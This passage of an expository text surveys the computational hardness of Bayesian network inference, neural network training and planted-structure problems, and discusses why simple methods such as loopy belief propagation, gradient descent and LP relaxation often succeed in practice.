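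Treewidth measures how large the largest table must be under the best elimination order. We first link every pair of variables that share a child and ignore the direction of the arrows, which gives the "moralised" graph. We then add links until every cycle of more than three variables has a shortcut, choosing them to keep the largest fully linked group as small as possible. The treewidth is the size of that group minus one. A chain has treewidth 1. A 20-by-20 grid, in which each variable has arrows from its left and upper neighbours, has treewidth 20, so its largest table has 2²¹ entries, or about two million. A 100-by-100 grid needs a table with 2¹⁰¹ entries.

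For yes-or-no variables, the total time is roughly 2ʷ times the number of variables, where w is the treewidth. This method can therefore handle a network with a million variables and treewidth 10, but not one with 200 variables and treewidth 100. Problems with running times like this are called fixed-parameter tractable, meaning the time is at most some function of a parameter times a fixed power of the input size. In the exact k-means algorithm for fixed k and d, by contrast, the power itself grows with k and d.

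Kwisthout, Bodlaender and van der Gaag, in *The Necessity of Bounded Treewidth for Efficient Inference in Bayesian Networks* (2010), asked whether a better algorithm could avoid the dependence on treewidth. They started from constraint satisfaction, the problem of choosing values for variables so that every listed pair of variables has an allowed combination. Dániel Marx had already shown that this problem takes a long time when the treewidth is large, assuming the Exponential Time Hypothesis. This hypothesis, which is stronger than P ≠ NP, states that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least cⁿ steps for some constant c above 1.

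In their reduction, Kwisthout and colleagues had to turn constraints into a Bayesian network without greatly raising the treewidth. They combined the constraints a few at a time, following the tree-like structure of the original problem, which adds at most three to the treewidth. A single variable meaning "all constraints hold" would have had every constraint as a parent, and moralising would have linked them all. They concluded that any algorithm that accepts arbitrary networks must take at least about ‖B‖ raised to the power w/log w, where ‖B‖ is the size of the network's description and w is its treewidth.

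So low treewidth is necessary for an algorithm to be fast on every network with a given treewidth, whatever is in its tables. The proof also relies on variables whose number of possible values grows without limit. The bound allows any extra factor that depends only on the graph, and for yes-or-no variables that factor could cover all the time brute force takes. The theorem also allows some networks with high treewidth to be easy. If the variables without parents are fair coins and every other variable is the parity of its parents, Gaussian elimination gives exact answers quickly at any treewidth. Kwisthout and colleagues left open whether some structural feature of the graph could help in a similar way.

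### When probabilities are not extreme

Estimation is easier when the tables contain no probabilities at or near 0 or 1. The hardness proofs use tables full of such values. *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) gives a sampling algorithm for networks without them. Each value of a variable has a highest and a lowest probability as the variable's parents vary, and the largest ratio of highest to lowest in the network is called the local variance bound, B. If every entry lies between 0.2 and 0.8, B is at most 4.

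Likelihood weighting, another sampling method, shows why B matters. It samples only the unobserved variables and weights each sample by the probability of the observed values given the sampled ones. With m observed variables, the largest weight is at most Bᵐ times the smallest. For B = 4 and five observations, this bound is 1,024, so a moderate number of samples gives a good estimate. For fifty observations, the bound is about 10³⁰, and a few very rare samples may dominate the estimate. According to Kwisthout, sampling can guarantee a small relative error in polynomial time if B and m are both bounded. If m is unbounded, guaranteeing even a small absolute error is NP-hard for any B above 1.

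Huggins concludes from the 1997 result that determinism is what makes inference hard, because a network with enough randomness cannot embed a SAT formula. This is a good guide for networks with little evidence, but not for the related problem of finding the single most probable assignment. Abdelbar, Hedetniemi and Hedetniemi proved in *Complexity of approximating MAPs for belief networks with bounded probabilities* that finding or approximating this assignment is still NP-hard when every probability is bounded away from zero.

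### Dense networks in practice

The medical network QMR-DT, which connects about 600 diseases to about 4,000 findings such as symptoms and test results, is far too dense for general-purpose exact methods. *Variational Probabilistic Inference and the QMR-DT Network* (Jaakkola and Jordan, 1999) reports that in a typical test case the moralised graph contains a fully linked group of about 150 variables. A table over that group would have about 10⁴⁵ entries. For networks like this, people use fast methods with no guarantee of accuracy.

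Gibbs sampling starts from any assignment that fits the evidence and repeatedly redraws one variable given the current values of the others. In the long run, it visits each assignment in proportion to its probability, but this can take very many steps. If two variables are each true half the time and agree with probability 0.9999, the sampler switches between "both true" and "both false" only about once in 10,000 steps, and if they always agree, it never switches.

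Variational methods replace the true distribution with a simpler one, adjusted to fit as closely as possible. They are often faster than sampling, but the simpler distribution may be unable to match the true one. For the two variables above, a common version that treats them as independent will settle near "both true" or near "both false", assigning almost all the probability to one of two equally likely outcomes.

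Belief propagation passes a message along each link of the network, summarising what the evidence on one side implies about the variable on the other. In a network without loops, each piece of evidence reaches each variable by only one route, so the answers are exact. Loopy belief propagation applies the same procedure to networks with loops. Evidence can then return to its starting point and be counted more than once, but engineers found that the method decodes error-correcting codes extremely well.

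Kevin Murphy, Yair Weiss and Michael Jordan (1999) tested whether this success extends to other networks in *Loopy Belief Propagation for Approximate Inference: An Empirical Study*. They compared loopy belief propagation's answers with exact ones on four kinds of network. These included ALARM, a 37-variable network for monitoring patients, and QMR-DT, for which a special-purpose method can give exact answers when a patient has few positive findings. The messages often converged, and when they did, the estimates were close to the exact probabilities. On QMR-DT the messages oscillated, and the values had no obvious relation to the right answers. Simple fixes stopped the oscillation but led to wrong results.

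So the method works well on some dense networks and fails badly on others, and users cannot always tell in advance which kind they have. Persistent oscillation is a warning sign, but if a fix stops the oscillation, the answer can still be wrong with nothing in the output to show it. Whether this matters depends on the size of the error. The slides *Probabilistic Inference and Accuracy Guarantees* note that 0.546780 and 0.546781 are equally good answers, but that 0.01 in place of 0.96 is typically not acceptable.

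### The most probable assignment in stable instances

Often the user needs only the single most probable assignment, called the MAP (maximum a posteriori) assignment, rather than probabilities. Labeling each part of a photograph as sky, tree or road is an example. Solomon Shimony proved in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* (1994) that finding this assignment is hard in general. Yet on many image problems, fast methods find the best assignment or come very close.

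One such method is linear programming relaxation. Suppose a program labels three regions of a photograph, each touching the other two. The first can be tree or sky, the second tree or road, and the third road or sky. Each pair of regions with different labels adds a penalty of 1, and each region given its less likely label (sky for the first, road for the second, sky for the third) adds a penalty of c. Lower total penalties correspond to higher probabilities. The most probable labelling is tree, tree, road, with a total penalty of 2.

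The relaxation also allows fractional labels, which makes the problem easy to solve. If every region is half one label and half the other, each pair differs by half, so the total is 1.5 + 1.5c. At c = 0.2 this is 1.8, below the best labelling's total of 2, so the relaxation returns fractions instead of a labelling. When c is above ⅓, no fractional solution has a total below 2, and the relaxation returns the best labelling.

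Hunter Lang, David Sontag and Aravindan Vijayaraghavan (2018) gave a condition that guarantees this in *Optimality of Approximate Inference Algorithms on Stable Instances*. Their theorem covers problems of this type in which each pair of neighbours with different labels adds a penalty. An instance is stable if its best labelling remains the only best one when any of these penalties are reduced by up to half. On stable instances, the relaxation always returns the best labelling. This is because any fractional solution can be rounded at random to real labels, with the expected penalty for each pair of neighbours at most doubling. If a fractional solution were better than the best labelling, halving some penalties would therefore make one of the rounded labellings at least as good as the best one, which stability rules out.

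In the example, the closest alternative labeling is tree, road, road, with an objective value of 2 + c. Halving the penalty between the first two regions lowers this to 1.5 + c, so the instance is stable only if c is above ½. The relaxation succeeds once c reaches ⅓, so stability is sufficient but not necessary for it to succeed.

The condition also seems too strict for real data, like the separation conditions for clustering. In *Block Stability for MAP Inference* (2019), Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan acknowledge that real instances don't seem to be stable as a whole. They prove that the relaxation still labels a region correctly if that region is stable in a suitable sense, and find that computer vision instances contain large regions of this kind. This comes closer to explaining practical success than most of the clustering results, because it combines a theorem about a method people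 use with measurements on data they care about. However, it explains only partial success, and only for labelling problems with this kind of penalty.

### Does approximation explain success?

Cognitive scientists have built Bayesian models of how people see, learn words and guess each other's goals. When critics objected that a brain could not perform NP-hard computations, supporters often replied that it only approximates them. Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij reject this reply in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* (2011). For example, finding the most probable explanation of a set of observations is NP-hard, and so is finding an explanation whose probability is close to the maximum. It is even NP-hard to find one with probability at least q, for any fixed q between 0 and 1.

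They accept that brains probably use quick, inexact methods that often run fast and perform well, but they argue that these methods can do so only on some of the inputs the model covers. To explain the success, a modeller has to restrict the inputs and show that the task is tractable under that restriction. If the restriction is low treewidth, for instance, computing the exact answer is also tractable, so approximation doesn't explain the success.

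The negative half of this argument follows directly from the hardness theorems. The positive half sets a stronger condition than success requires. A method may do well because bad inputs are rare, even if the good ones share no property that anyone can name. Industrial SAT formulas may be an example, since nobody has yet found such a property for them. Researchers can know that inputs are favourable long before they know what makes them so.

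In *Bridging the gap between theory and practice of approximate Bayesian inference* (2013), Kwisthout and van Rooij describe what a full account would contain. The modeller should define "approximation", because an explanation may be almost as probable as the best one without resembling it, or resemble it but be far less probable. Approximation can also mean using a method that probably returns the best explanation. If the approximate task is still NP-hard, the modeller should identify certain features of the input, prove that the task is tractable when they are small, and give evidence that they stay small in real life.

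In one model, people choose the explanation that is best under the largest number of settings of the facts they haven't observed. An algorithm for this model picks settings at random, finds the best explanation for each, and takes a majority vote. Each vote is fast to compute if the network has low treewidth and its variables have few possible values. The number of votes needed depends on how much the unobserved facts affect which explanation is best. If the same explanation is best under 90% of settings, 11 votes give the wrong winner about three times in 10,000. If the split between two explanations is 51 to 49, it takes nearly 7,000 votes to reduce the risk of error to 5%.

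Their evidence about real minds is much weaker than the mathematics. To support low treewidth, they argue that limiting treewidth helps machine-learning programs avoid overfitting, and that people seem to avoid overfitting too. They know of no study directly confirming that unobserved facts usually matter little. The example therefore shows how human inference could be tractable, but doesn't establish that it is tractable for this reason.

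Levy (2023), in *Can Bayesian Models of Cognition Show That We Are Epistemically Rational*, also rejects the appeal to approximation, calling it "simply mistaken" on a reasonable understanding of the word. But rejecting that appeal doesn't mean rejecting Bayesian models. van Rooij (2015), in *How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science's blessing*, argues that an NP-hard theory of a mental ability may be correct for every input people handle but also cover too many others. She calls such a theory an overgeneralisation and recommends looking for narrower versions that are tractable but still general enough to describe the ability. On this view, when people perform a task well but its formal version is NP-hard, the formal version probably includes inputs that the task does not.

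## Training neural networks

Training neural networks, the main tool of modern machine learning, is NP-hard in general. In the earlier cases, simple methods did well because the inputs that arise in practice are easier than the worst ones. With neural networks, engineers can also change the problem by choosing a larger network, which is often easier to fit to the same data.

### The training problem

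A neural network is made of units called neurons, or nodes. Each neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a number called a weight, adds up the results and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed activation function to the total. A linear threshold neuron outputs +1 if the total is above zero and −1 otherwise. A rectified linear unit, or ReLU, outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Neurons between the inputs and the outputs are called hidden neurons.

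An instance of the training problem consists of an architecture (which neurons connect to which), n examples with their desired outputs, a measure of error and a target error. The problem is to decide whether any weights and biases bring the total error down to the target. Suppose the inputs 1, 2 and 3 should give the outputs 1, 2 and 1. A single ReLU cannot fit these examples, because its output never rises and then falls as the input increases. Two hidden ReLUs can fit them exactly by computing max(0, x) − max(0, 2x − 4).

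### Three nodes are enough

In 1988, Blum and Rivest proved in *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete* that training is hard even for one very simple architecture. Two hidden linear threshold nodes each receive all n yes-or-no inputs, and a third linear threshold node combines their outputs. Stephen Judd had already shown that training is NP-complete even when the network only has to be right on two-thirds of the examples, but his networks were irregular and grew with the number of inputs.

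Blum and Rivest's proof starts from the set splitting problem. Given some items and a list of groups of those items, the task is to divide the items into two sets so that no group falls entirely within one set. Each example in the translation is a string of n bits, labelled + or −:

- The string of all zeros is labelled +.
- For each item, the string with a single 1 in that item's position is labelled −.
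- For each group, the string with a 1 in the position of every member is labelled +.

With three items and the groups {1, 2} and {2, 3}, the − examples are 100, 010 and 001, and the + examples are 000, 110 and 011. Suppose the output node gives + exactly when both hidden nodes do. Then both hidden nodes must give + for every + example, and each − example must get − from at least one of them.

The division into {1, 3} and {2} solves the splitting problem and also gives the weights. The first hidden node has weights −1, 3 and −1 and accepts any total above −½. It rejects 100 and 001, which give −1, and accepts 000, 110 and 011, which give 0, 2 and 2. The second node has weights 3, −1 and 3, so it rejects 010 and accepts all the + examples.

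The translation also works in reverse. If a network fits the examples, we can put each item in the set of a hidden node that rejects its string. Suppose items 1 and 2 form a group and are both in the first node's set. The first node accepts 000, so its cut-off is below zero, and the weights of items 1 and 2 must each be below that cut-off. Their sum is lower still, so the node would reject 110, which it has to accept. So no group can fall entirely within one set. Blum and Rivest add six more examples to rule out every other way of combining the hidden nodes.

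Blum and Rivest point out that a different network may be easy to train on the same examples. Suppose a network has two hidden nodes and an output node that gives + when they disagree. Training this network is also NP-complete, at least if inputs can take three values. Each hidden node outputs the sign of a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, so the two nodes disagree when the product of their sums is negative. Multiplied out, this product is a weighted sum of the original inputs and the products of pairs of inputs, plus a constant. A single node that receives the pairwise products as extra inputs can therefore fit everything the three-node network can, and linear programming finds its weights in polynomial time. For a network with 100 inputs, this adds about 5,000 more. Learning theorists call this "improper learning" because the learner may return a different kind of model from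 the one in the original problem.

### Hardness with only two inputs

Training a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs and one output takes polynomial time if the numbers of hidden neurons and inputs are fixed, just as exact k-means clustering does if the numbers of clusters and dimensions are fixed. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, credit the best exact algorithm to Arora and colleagues. Its running time grows as 2ᵏnᵈᵏ for k hidden neurons, d inputs and n examples. With three neurons, two inputs and a thousand examples, that is already 8 × 10¹⁸ steps, or about 250 years at a billion steps a second.

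Arora and colleagues asked whether fixing d alone would allow a polynomial-time algorithm. Froese and Hertrich proved that the problem is NP-hard even for d = 2. Their proof uses "levees", which are long, straight, flat-topped ridges that each take four ReLUs to form. They arrange data points so that four ReLUs can fit them only by forming a levee at one of a few permitted angles. The angle represents a choice, and several linked choices encode a version of SAT in which exactly one variable in each clause must be true.

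The hard instances in this proof have a target error of zero. Any fixed multiple of zero is still zero, so if P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time method can guarantee any approximation ratio. Planar k-means is much easier to approximate, since a polynomial-time method can come within any chosen percentage of the optimum. Coming within a fixed amount of the lowest error is closer to what an engineer wants, but Froese and Hertrich leave open how the number of inputs affects the difficulty of doing so.

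*New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (2026) notes that training is NP-hard even for networks with no hidden neurons if the number of inputs can grow. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that minimizing the number of hidden neurons in a two-hidden-layer ReLU network is NP-hard even with a single input.

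### Exact weights and the real numbers

Some versions of the training problem are probably harder than anything in NP. They are complete for the class ∃ℝ (the "existential theory of the reals"), whose central problem is to decide whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities with integer coefficients has a real solution. For example, the system x² + y² ≤ 1 and 2xy ≥ 1 has exactly two real solutions, x = y = 1/√2 and x = y = −1/√2.

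∃ℝ contains NP, because the equation x(1 − x) = 0 forces x to be 0 or 1, and each clause of a SAT formula can then be written as an inequality. Most theorists believe that ∃ℝ is larger than NP. The obvious certificate is the solution itself, but a solution such as 1/√2 has infinitely many digits. *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow, 2021) gives packing eleven unit squares into the smallest possible square as a small but difficult problem of this kind. At the time, mathematicians knew only that the side of that square is between about 3.79 and 3.88.

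Abrahamsen and colleagues proved that training is ∃ℝ-complete, but they chose network connections that make it especially difficult. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) proves the same result for networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of ReLUs, two outputs and every possible connection between neighbouring layers.

In their proof, each unknown number is the slope of a strip in the graph of the network's function. Where several strips cross, a data point can force their slopes to satisfy an equation such as x + y = z. The proof also needs equations of the form x·y = 1, which require the second output. Both outputs use the same hidden neurons, so their graphs bend along the same lines, which relates a slope in one output nonlinearly to a slope in the other. With only one output, the problem is in NP. Bertschinger and colleagues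 also show that some data sets of whole numbers can be fitted exactly only with irrational weights.

Abrahamsen and colleagues suggest that ∃ℝ-completeness explains why engineers train networks by gradual adjustment instead of using SAT solvers and similar tools. They also acknowledge that computers store weights with limited precision, which is a serious gap in the explanation. In *Why ReLU?*, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) study networks whose weights are fractions of polynomially bounded length. With this restriction, training a deep ReLU network is NP-complete, so the additional difficulty came from allowing exact real numbers. The activation function matters much more in their model. If the neurons square their inputs, training is #P-hard, like counting the solutions of a SAT formula. Each squaring can double the number of digits, so 50 layers can produce a number with about 10¹⁵ digits.

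### Why larger networks are easier to fit

Froese and Hertrich assume that there are fewer hidden neurons than examples, because otherwise a perfect fit always exists unless two identical inputs have different desired outputs. A program can construct this fit by first choosing a direction along which all n inputs have different positions and numbering the examples in that order. It places the first neuron's bend before the first example, the second neuron's bend between the first and second examples, and so on, so that each neuron affects only its own example and later ones. It then sets the first neuron's weight to fit the first example, the second neuron's weight to fit the second, and so on. Setting the weights takes n short calculations and no search.

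A network with many more adjustable weights than it needs to fit its examples is called overparameterised. *Gradient Descent Provably Optimizes Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Du, Poczós and colleagues, 2018) mentions an image-recognition network with 100 times as many weights as training examples. The hardness theorems have little bearing on such a network because they concern finding the best fit for a small, fixed network, and an engineer who only wants good predictions has no reason to keep the network small. Large language models fit this description less well, because many of them have fewer weights than there are words in their training data, but they don't need a perfect fit either.

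Engineers train networks with gradient descent, not with the construction above, which uses only one direction in the data. Gradient descent starts from random weights, calculates how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. It may not find a perfect fit even when one exists.

A single ReLU neuron without a bias outputs max(0, wx), and it can be trained on one example in which the input 1 should give the output 1. If w starts at 0.5, gradient descent raises it to 1. If w starts at −1, the output is 0 and small changes to w don't affect it, so gradient descent never moves w. In a network that adds up the outputs of m such neurons, gradient descent gets stuck only when all m weights start out negative. If each weight is equally likely to start positive or negative, the chance of this is one half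 with one neuron and about one in a million with twenty.

### The proof for very wide networks

Du and colleagues proved that for a sufficiently wide network with one hidden layer, gradient descent from random weights almost always reaches zero training error. They keep the output weights fixed, train only the hidden neurons, and follow the network's predictions instead of its weights. When the steps are very small, the predictions change according to

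rate of change of prediction i = Σⱼ Hᵢⱼ × (desired output j − prediction j).

Hᵢⱼ is the dot product of inputs xᵢ and xⱼ, multiplied by the share of hidden neurons that are active on both. It measures how much correcting the prediction for example j changes the prediction for example i.

If H stayed constant, the errors would split into n patterns, each shrinking exponentially at a rate equal to one of H's eigenvalues. For two inputs of length 1 at right angles, both rates are 0.5 in a very wide network. If the angle is 10 degrees, the rate is about 0.965 when the two errors are equal and 0.035 when they are opposite. So the network quickly learns to give similar inputs the same answer, but takes about 28 times as long to learn to tell them apart. The lowest rate, λ₀, is above zero as long as no two inputs are multiples of each other.

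H changes during training only when a neuron switches on or off for some example. In a wide network, many neurons contribute to each prediction, so each neuron's weights need to change only slightly to correct the errors, and few neurons switch. As long as H stays close to its starting value, the errors shrink exponentially, which keeps the weights from moving far enough to change H much. Du and colleagues show that with enough neurons, H stays close to its starting value and the errors shrink exponentially throughout training.

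The number of neurons the theorem requires grows as n⁶/(λ₀⁴δ³), where n is the number of training examples and δ is the permitted chance of failure. For a thousand examples, n⁶ is 10¹⁸. Moving the two inputs from 90 degrees apart to 10 reduces λ₀ enough to multiply the requirement by about 40,000.

Later proofs require far fewer neurons. Nguyen (2021), in *On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent*, notes that earlier proofs for deep ReLU networks required at least about n⁸ neurons in every hidden layer. His own proof requires only one wide layer, whose width grows as n, n² or n³ depending on how the weights are initialized. *Global Convergence of Deep Networks with One Wide Layer* (2020) requires one layer of exactly n neurons, but its proof doesn't cover ReLUs. For sorting inputs into two classes, *How Much Over-parameterization Is Sufficient to Learn Deep ReLU Networks?* (2019)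 reduces the required width to a power of log n.

*Convergence of Shallow ReLU Networks on Weakly Interacting Data* (Dana, Pillaud-Vivien and Bach, 2025) shows that a network with one hidden layer needs only about log n neurons for training to converge on n examples, provided the inputs have many dimensions and are nearly uncorrelated. So few neurons may be enough because every example is still likely to start with at least one active neuron. If each neuron starts out active on a given example half the time, the chance that any of a million examples has no active neuron is only about one in a million with 40 neurons. However, real data often contain many similar inputs, which the assumption of weak correlation excludes.

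### The objection from lazy training

Even with realistic widths, proofs in the style of Du and colleagues may describe the wrong kind of training. In these proofs the weights hardly move, so the network behaves almost like a linear model, in which a given change in a weight always has the same effect on the output. In *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018) call this "lazy training" and show that it depends little on the model being a neural network. If a model's output starts near zero and we multiply it by 1,000, the weights need to move only a thousandth as far to produce the same change. Over such a short distance, almost any smooth model is nearly linear.

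Linear models are easy to train, but their features are fixed from the start. A lazily trained network can therefore only reweight the random features it started with. Chizat and colleagues compared lazy and ordinary training on data generated by a network with three hidden neurons. Ordinary training found the directions of those neurons. Lazy training also brought the training error close to zero, but its predictions on new data were worse. In other experiments, image-recognition networks lost accuracy as their training became lazier, until they did no better than some classical linear methods. Chizat and colleagues conclude that lazy training is unlikely to explain the success of neural networks on difficult tasks.

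Theorists have made some progress since then, but no theorem yet combines everything an engineer would want. The mean-field approach treats neurons as moving particles. According to *Global Convergence and Error Propagation in Neural Gradient Flows* (2026), it gives convergence to the lowest error and allows the network to learn features, but only for networks with one hidden layer. The original results also assume infinitely many neurons. *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures* (2026) covers networks with both wide and narrow layers and doesn't assume lazy training, but it guarantees only that gradient descent comes close to a stationary point, where small changes to the weights no longer reduce the error appreciably. Such a point may not be the best solution.

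Even in the lazy setting, the usual theory predicts training times badly. *Label-NTK Alignments and A Tighter Convergence Bound in the NTK Regime* (2026) finds that the standard bound on the error is typically almost flat, while the measured error falls quickly. The bound uses the lowest rate, λ₀, for every pattern of errors. In the example with two inputs 10 degrees apart, it would use a rate of 0.035 even if both inputs should get the same answer and the true rate is 0.965.

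Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, are optimistic about the field but call current understanding "primitive". They say engineers still find most training methods by trial and error. They expect the eventual theory to resemble physics, with accurate predictions of average behaviour rather than worst-case guarantees. Under certain assumptions, theorists can explain why wide networks fit their data, but the evidence that gradient descent works on networks used in practice is still mostly experimental.

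### Random labels

In the best-known experiment on how easily networks fit data, Zhang and colleagues replaced the labels in standard image collections with random ones (*Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, 2016). A picture of a frog might now be labelled "truck". Networks that normally did well on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images in ten classes, fitted the random labels perfectly without any change to the training settings. Their error rate on new images was close to 90%, the same as guessing among ten classes. On ImageNet, which has more than a million images in 1,000 classes, a network still fitted about 95% of the random training labels.

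Training also succeeded when the images were random noise, and the error began to fall sooner than it did for real images with random labels. The example with two inputs suggests that it fell sooner because images of pure noise are all very different from each other. Real images can be very similar, and random labels often require the network to give similar images different answers, which is slow to learn.

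Easy instances of clustering, SAT and Bayesian inference seem to be easy largely because their inputs have structure. But the networks fitted random labels, which have no structure, so an explanation of why large networks fit their training data can't depend on the labels following a pattern.

The remaining question is why networks generalise, meaning that they do well on new data. The classical answer was that a learner generalises if it can choose only from a fairly small set of functions, because a function from a small set is unlikely to fit many examples by luck. For N functions and n training examples, a standard bound on the gap between the error on new data and the training error is roughly √(ln N/(2n)). A network that can fit any labelling of 50,000 images in ten classes has at least 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ functions to choose from. The bound is then about 1.07, which is useless because an error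 rate cannot exceed 1.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) describes the puzzle that the learner generalises well even though the set of functions it can learn isn't simple. Engineers often use regularisation, such as a penalty on large weights, to discourage complicated solutions. Zhang and colleagues found that regularisation can improve results on new data, but is neither necessary nor sufficient for networks to generalise well.

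### No free lunch and inductive bias

Many functions fit the same training examples perfectly, so a learner's success on new data depends on which one it selects. The tendencies that determine this selection are its inductive bias. The no-free-lunch theorems show that every learner needs an inductive bias.

Suppose an input consists of three yes-or-no answers, so there are eight possible inputs. A learner has seen the correct labels, 0 or 1, for six of them. The other two could have any of four combinations of labels. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right for one combination, one right for two combinations and neither right for the last. On average over the four, it gets half of the unseen labels right, no better than tossing a coin. The same argument works for any number of inputs and any learner, so no learner beats another on unseen inputs when all labellings count equally.

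The theorem depends on that last condition, and real problems don't satisfy it. Almost all possible labellings have no pattern, which can be shown using Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that produces some data. A list of N binary labels takes N bits to write out in full. There are fewer than 2^(N−100) programs shorter than N − 100 bits, so fewer than one list in 10³⁰ can be shortened by more than 100 bits. Labellings that follow a rule a short program can express belong to this tiny minority, so an average over all labellings provides almost no information about them.

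*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share much structure, and that the preferences of neural networks suit this structure well. In principle, a general preference for simple explanations is enough to learn from data of low complexity, so a learner doesn't need a separate bias for each subject. But no program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general, so the ideal learner of this kind is not practical. A short description also doesn't guarantee fast learning. Parity functions have very short descriptions but can be extremely hard to learn from noisy examples.

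Part of a network's bias comes from gradient descent itself. Suppose a model's output is w₁ + w₂ and the desired output is 2. Infinitely many pairs of weights solve this, including (2, 0) and (100, −98). Starting from (0, 0), gradient descent changes both weights equally and stops at (1, 1), the solution closest to (0, 0). In larger networks, the result also depends on which weights the engineer trains. Du and colleagues note that training only the hidden layer or only the output layer can bring the training error to zero, but the two networks learn different functions.

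An inductive bias that suits the data is a plausible explanation for good generalisation, but the explanation is circular if the only evidence for such a bias is that the network does well on those data. Theorists can partly avoid this problem for lazy training, because they can calculate from H which patterns a network will learn quickly and compare them with the real labels before training begins. Networks that learn their own features are harder to analyse because H changes during training. A full explanation would also need a description of what real data have in common, and Simon and colleagues say that data distributions "have defied simple characterization".

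## Problems that stay hard on typical instances

In most of the cases so far, simple methods fail only on unusual instances, and the data people collect are easier. Random 3-SAT near its threshold was an exception, and statistics and learning theory have others. In many of them, the data are random except for a hidden solution, often called planted structure. We often know that the data are sufficient to find the solution, but nobody knows a fast way to find it.

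*Computational lower bounds in latent models* (Even, Giraud and Verzelen, 2025) notes that worst-case notions such as NP-hardness don't suit random data, so theorists have had to look for other evidence of hardness.

### Planted clique

A clique is a set of vertices in a graph with an edge between every two of them. In the planted clique problem, we start with n vertices and toss a coin for each pair to decide whether to join them with an edge. We then pick k vertices at random and join every pair among them. The task is to find those k vertices, or at least to distinguish the graph from one without a planted clique.

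Some cliques arise by chance. The largest has about 2 log₂ n vertices, or about 40 in a graph with a million vertices. (The formula is slightly too high at this size, since the expected number of cliques with even 34 vertices is below 0.001.) A planted clique larger than this would be the largest in the graph, so a search with unlimited time could find it. But checking every set of 40 vertices in a graph of a million would mean checking about 10¹⁹² sets.

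Fast methods need a much larger clique. The simplest method counts each vertex's neighbours. In a graph with a million vertices, a typical vertex has about 500,000 neighbours, with a standard deviation of 500. Belonging to a planted clique of k vertices adds about k/2 neighbours. If k is 10,000, the clique's members have 5,000 extra neighbours, or ten standard deviations, and are easy to pick out. If k is 1,000, they have only 500 extra, or one standard deviation, and about 160,000 other vertices have at least as many neighbours by chance.

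Better methods combine weak evidence from the whole graph. Kunisky and Mao review several in *Improved polynomial-time algorithms for detecting and recovering planted Θ(√n)-cliques* (2026). In 1998 Alon, Krivelevich and Sudakov used an eigenvector of the graph's adjacency matrix (the table of which vertices are joined) to find cliques of at least 10√n vertices. In 2015 Deshpande and Montanari lowered this minimum to about 0.61√n, or 607 vertices in a graph of a million, with a method that takes little longer than reading the graph. Kunisky and Mao's own algorithm lowers it to 0.332√n, or 332 vertices in the same graph, and takes about n^2.37 steps.

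Guessing members of the clique can lower the number further. If we correctly guess one member and discard every vertex that isn't its neighbour, the rest of the clique remains but about half of the other vertices disappear. This raises the ratio of the clique's size to the square root of the graph's size by a factor of about √2. A random guess is right about once in √n tries, so the two correct guesses needed to halve the size of clique we can find multiply the running time by about n. Kunisky and Mao's method adds less running time for the same reduction, but it still needs about n^4.2 steps for cliques of 0.076√n vertices. Taken at face value, that means more than 10²⁵ steps to find 76 vertices in a million, or about 500 million years at a billion steps a second.

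For any fixed fraction of √n, a polynomial-time method can therefore find cliques of that size, although the polynomial may be enormous. For cliques whose size grows more slowly, such as n^0.4, the number of guesses would have to keep growing with n, and the running time would exceed every polynomial. Nobody knows a polynomial-time method for such cliques. Many researchers assume that none exists and have used this assumption to show that other statistical problems are hard too.

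### Mixtures of many groups

Planted clique is an artificial puzzle, but a similar gap appears in clustering. Suppose n points come from K groups of about equal size in d dimensions. Each point is its group's centre plus independent Gaussian noise with variance 1 in every coordinate. Let Δ be the smallest distance between two centres. The question is how large Δ² must be before a method can assign points to their groups better than random guessing.

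Even, Giraud and Verzelen (2024), in *Computation-information gap in high-dimensional clustering*, studied the case where there are at least as many dimensions as points and K is larger than some constant. Their results, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors at the upper boundary, are:

| Squared separation Δ² | What is possible |
|---|---|
| Below about √(dK log K/n) | No method can reliably recover the groups, however long it runs |
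| Between that and the smaller of √(dK²/n) and √d | Exact k-means recovers them, but no known fast method does |
| Above the smaller of √(dK²/n) and √d | Known fast methods recover them |

For 10,000 points in 10,000 dimensions and 100 groups, the formulas give a lower boundary of about 21 and an upper one of 100.

The √d in the table comes from methods that compare points two at a time. Two points from the same group have an average squared distance of 2d, with a standard deviation of about 2.8√d. For points from different groups, the average is larger by at least Δ². In the example, the average is 20,000 and the standard deviation is about 283, so a difference of 21 is too small to detect in any single comparison. Minimising the k-means objective uses all the points of a group together, so small differences can add up, but computing the exact minimum is NP-hard in general.

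This is difficult to reconcile with the view that clustering is hard only when it doesn't matter, because in the middle range real groups exist and the lowest-cost clustering would reveal them. Hartigan's correction made Lloyd's method work on some high-dimensional data, but nobody knows a similar fix for the middle range.

The gap appears only with many groups and a limited number of points. With two groups there is no gap, according to Even and colleagues, because a simple variant of Lloyd's method succeeds at the smallest separation at which any method can. With a very large number of points, the gap nearly disappears for any K. In 2022 Liu and Li gave a polynomial-time method that works once Δ² is slightly above log K, the minimum for any method, but only if the number of points exceeds some large, unspecified power of dK.

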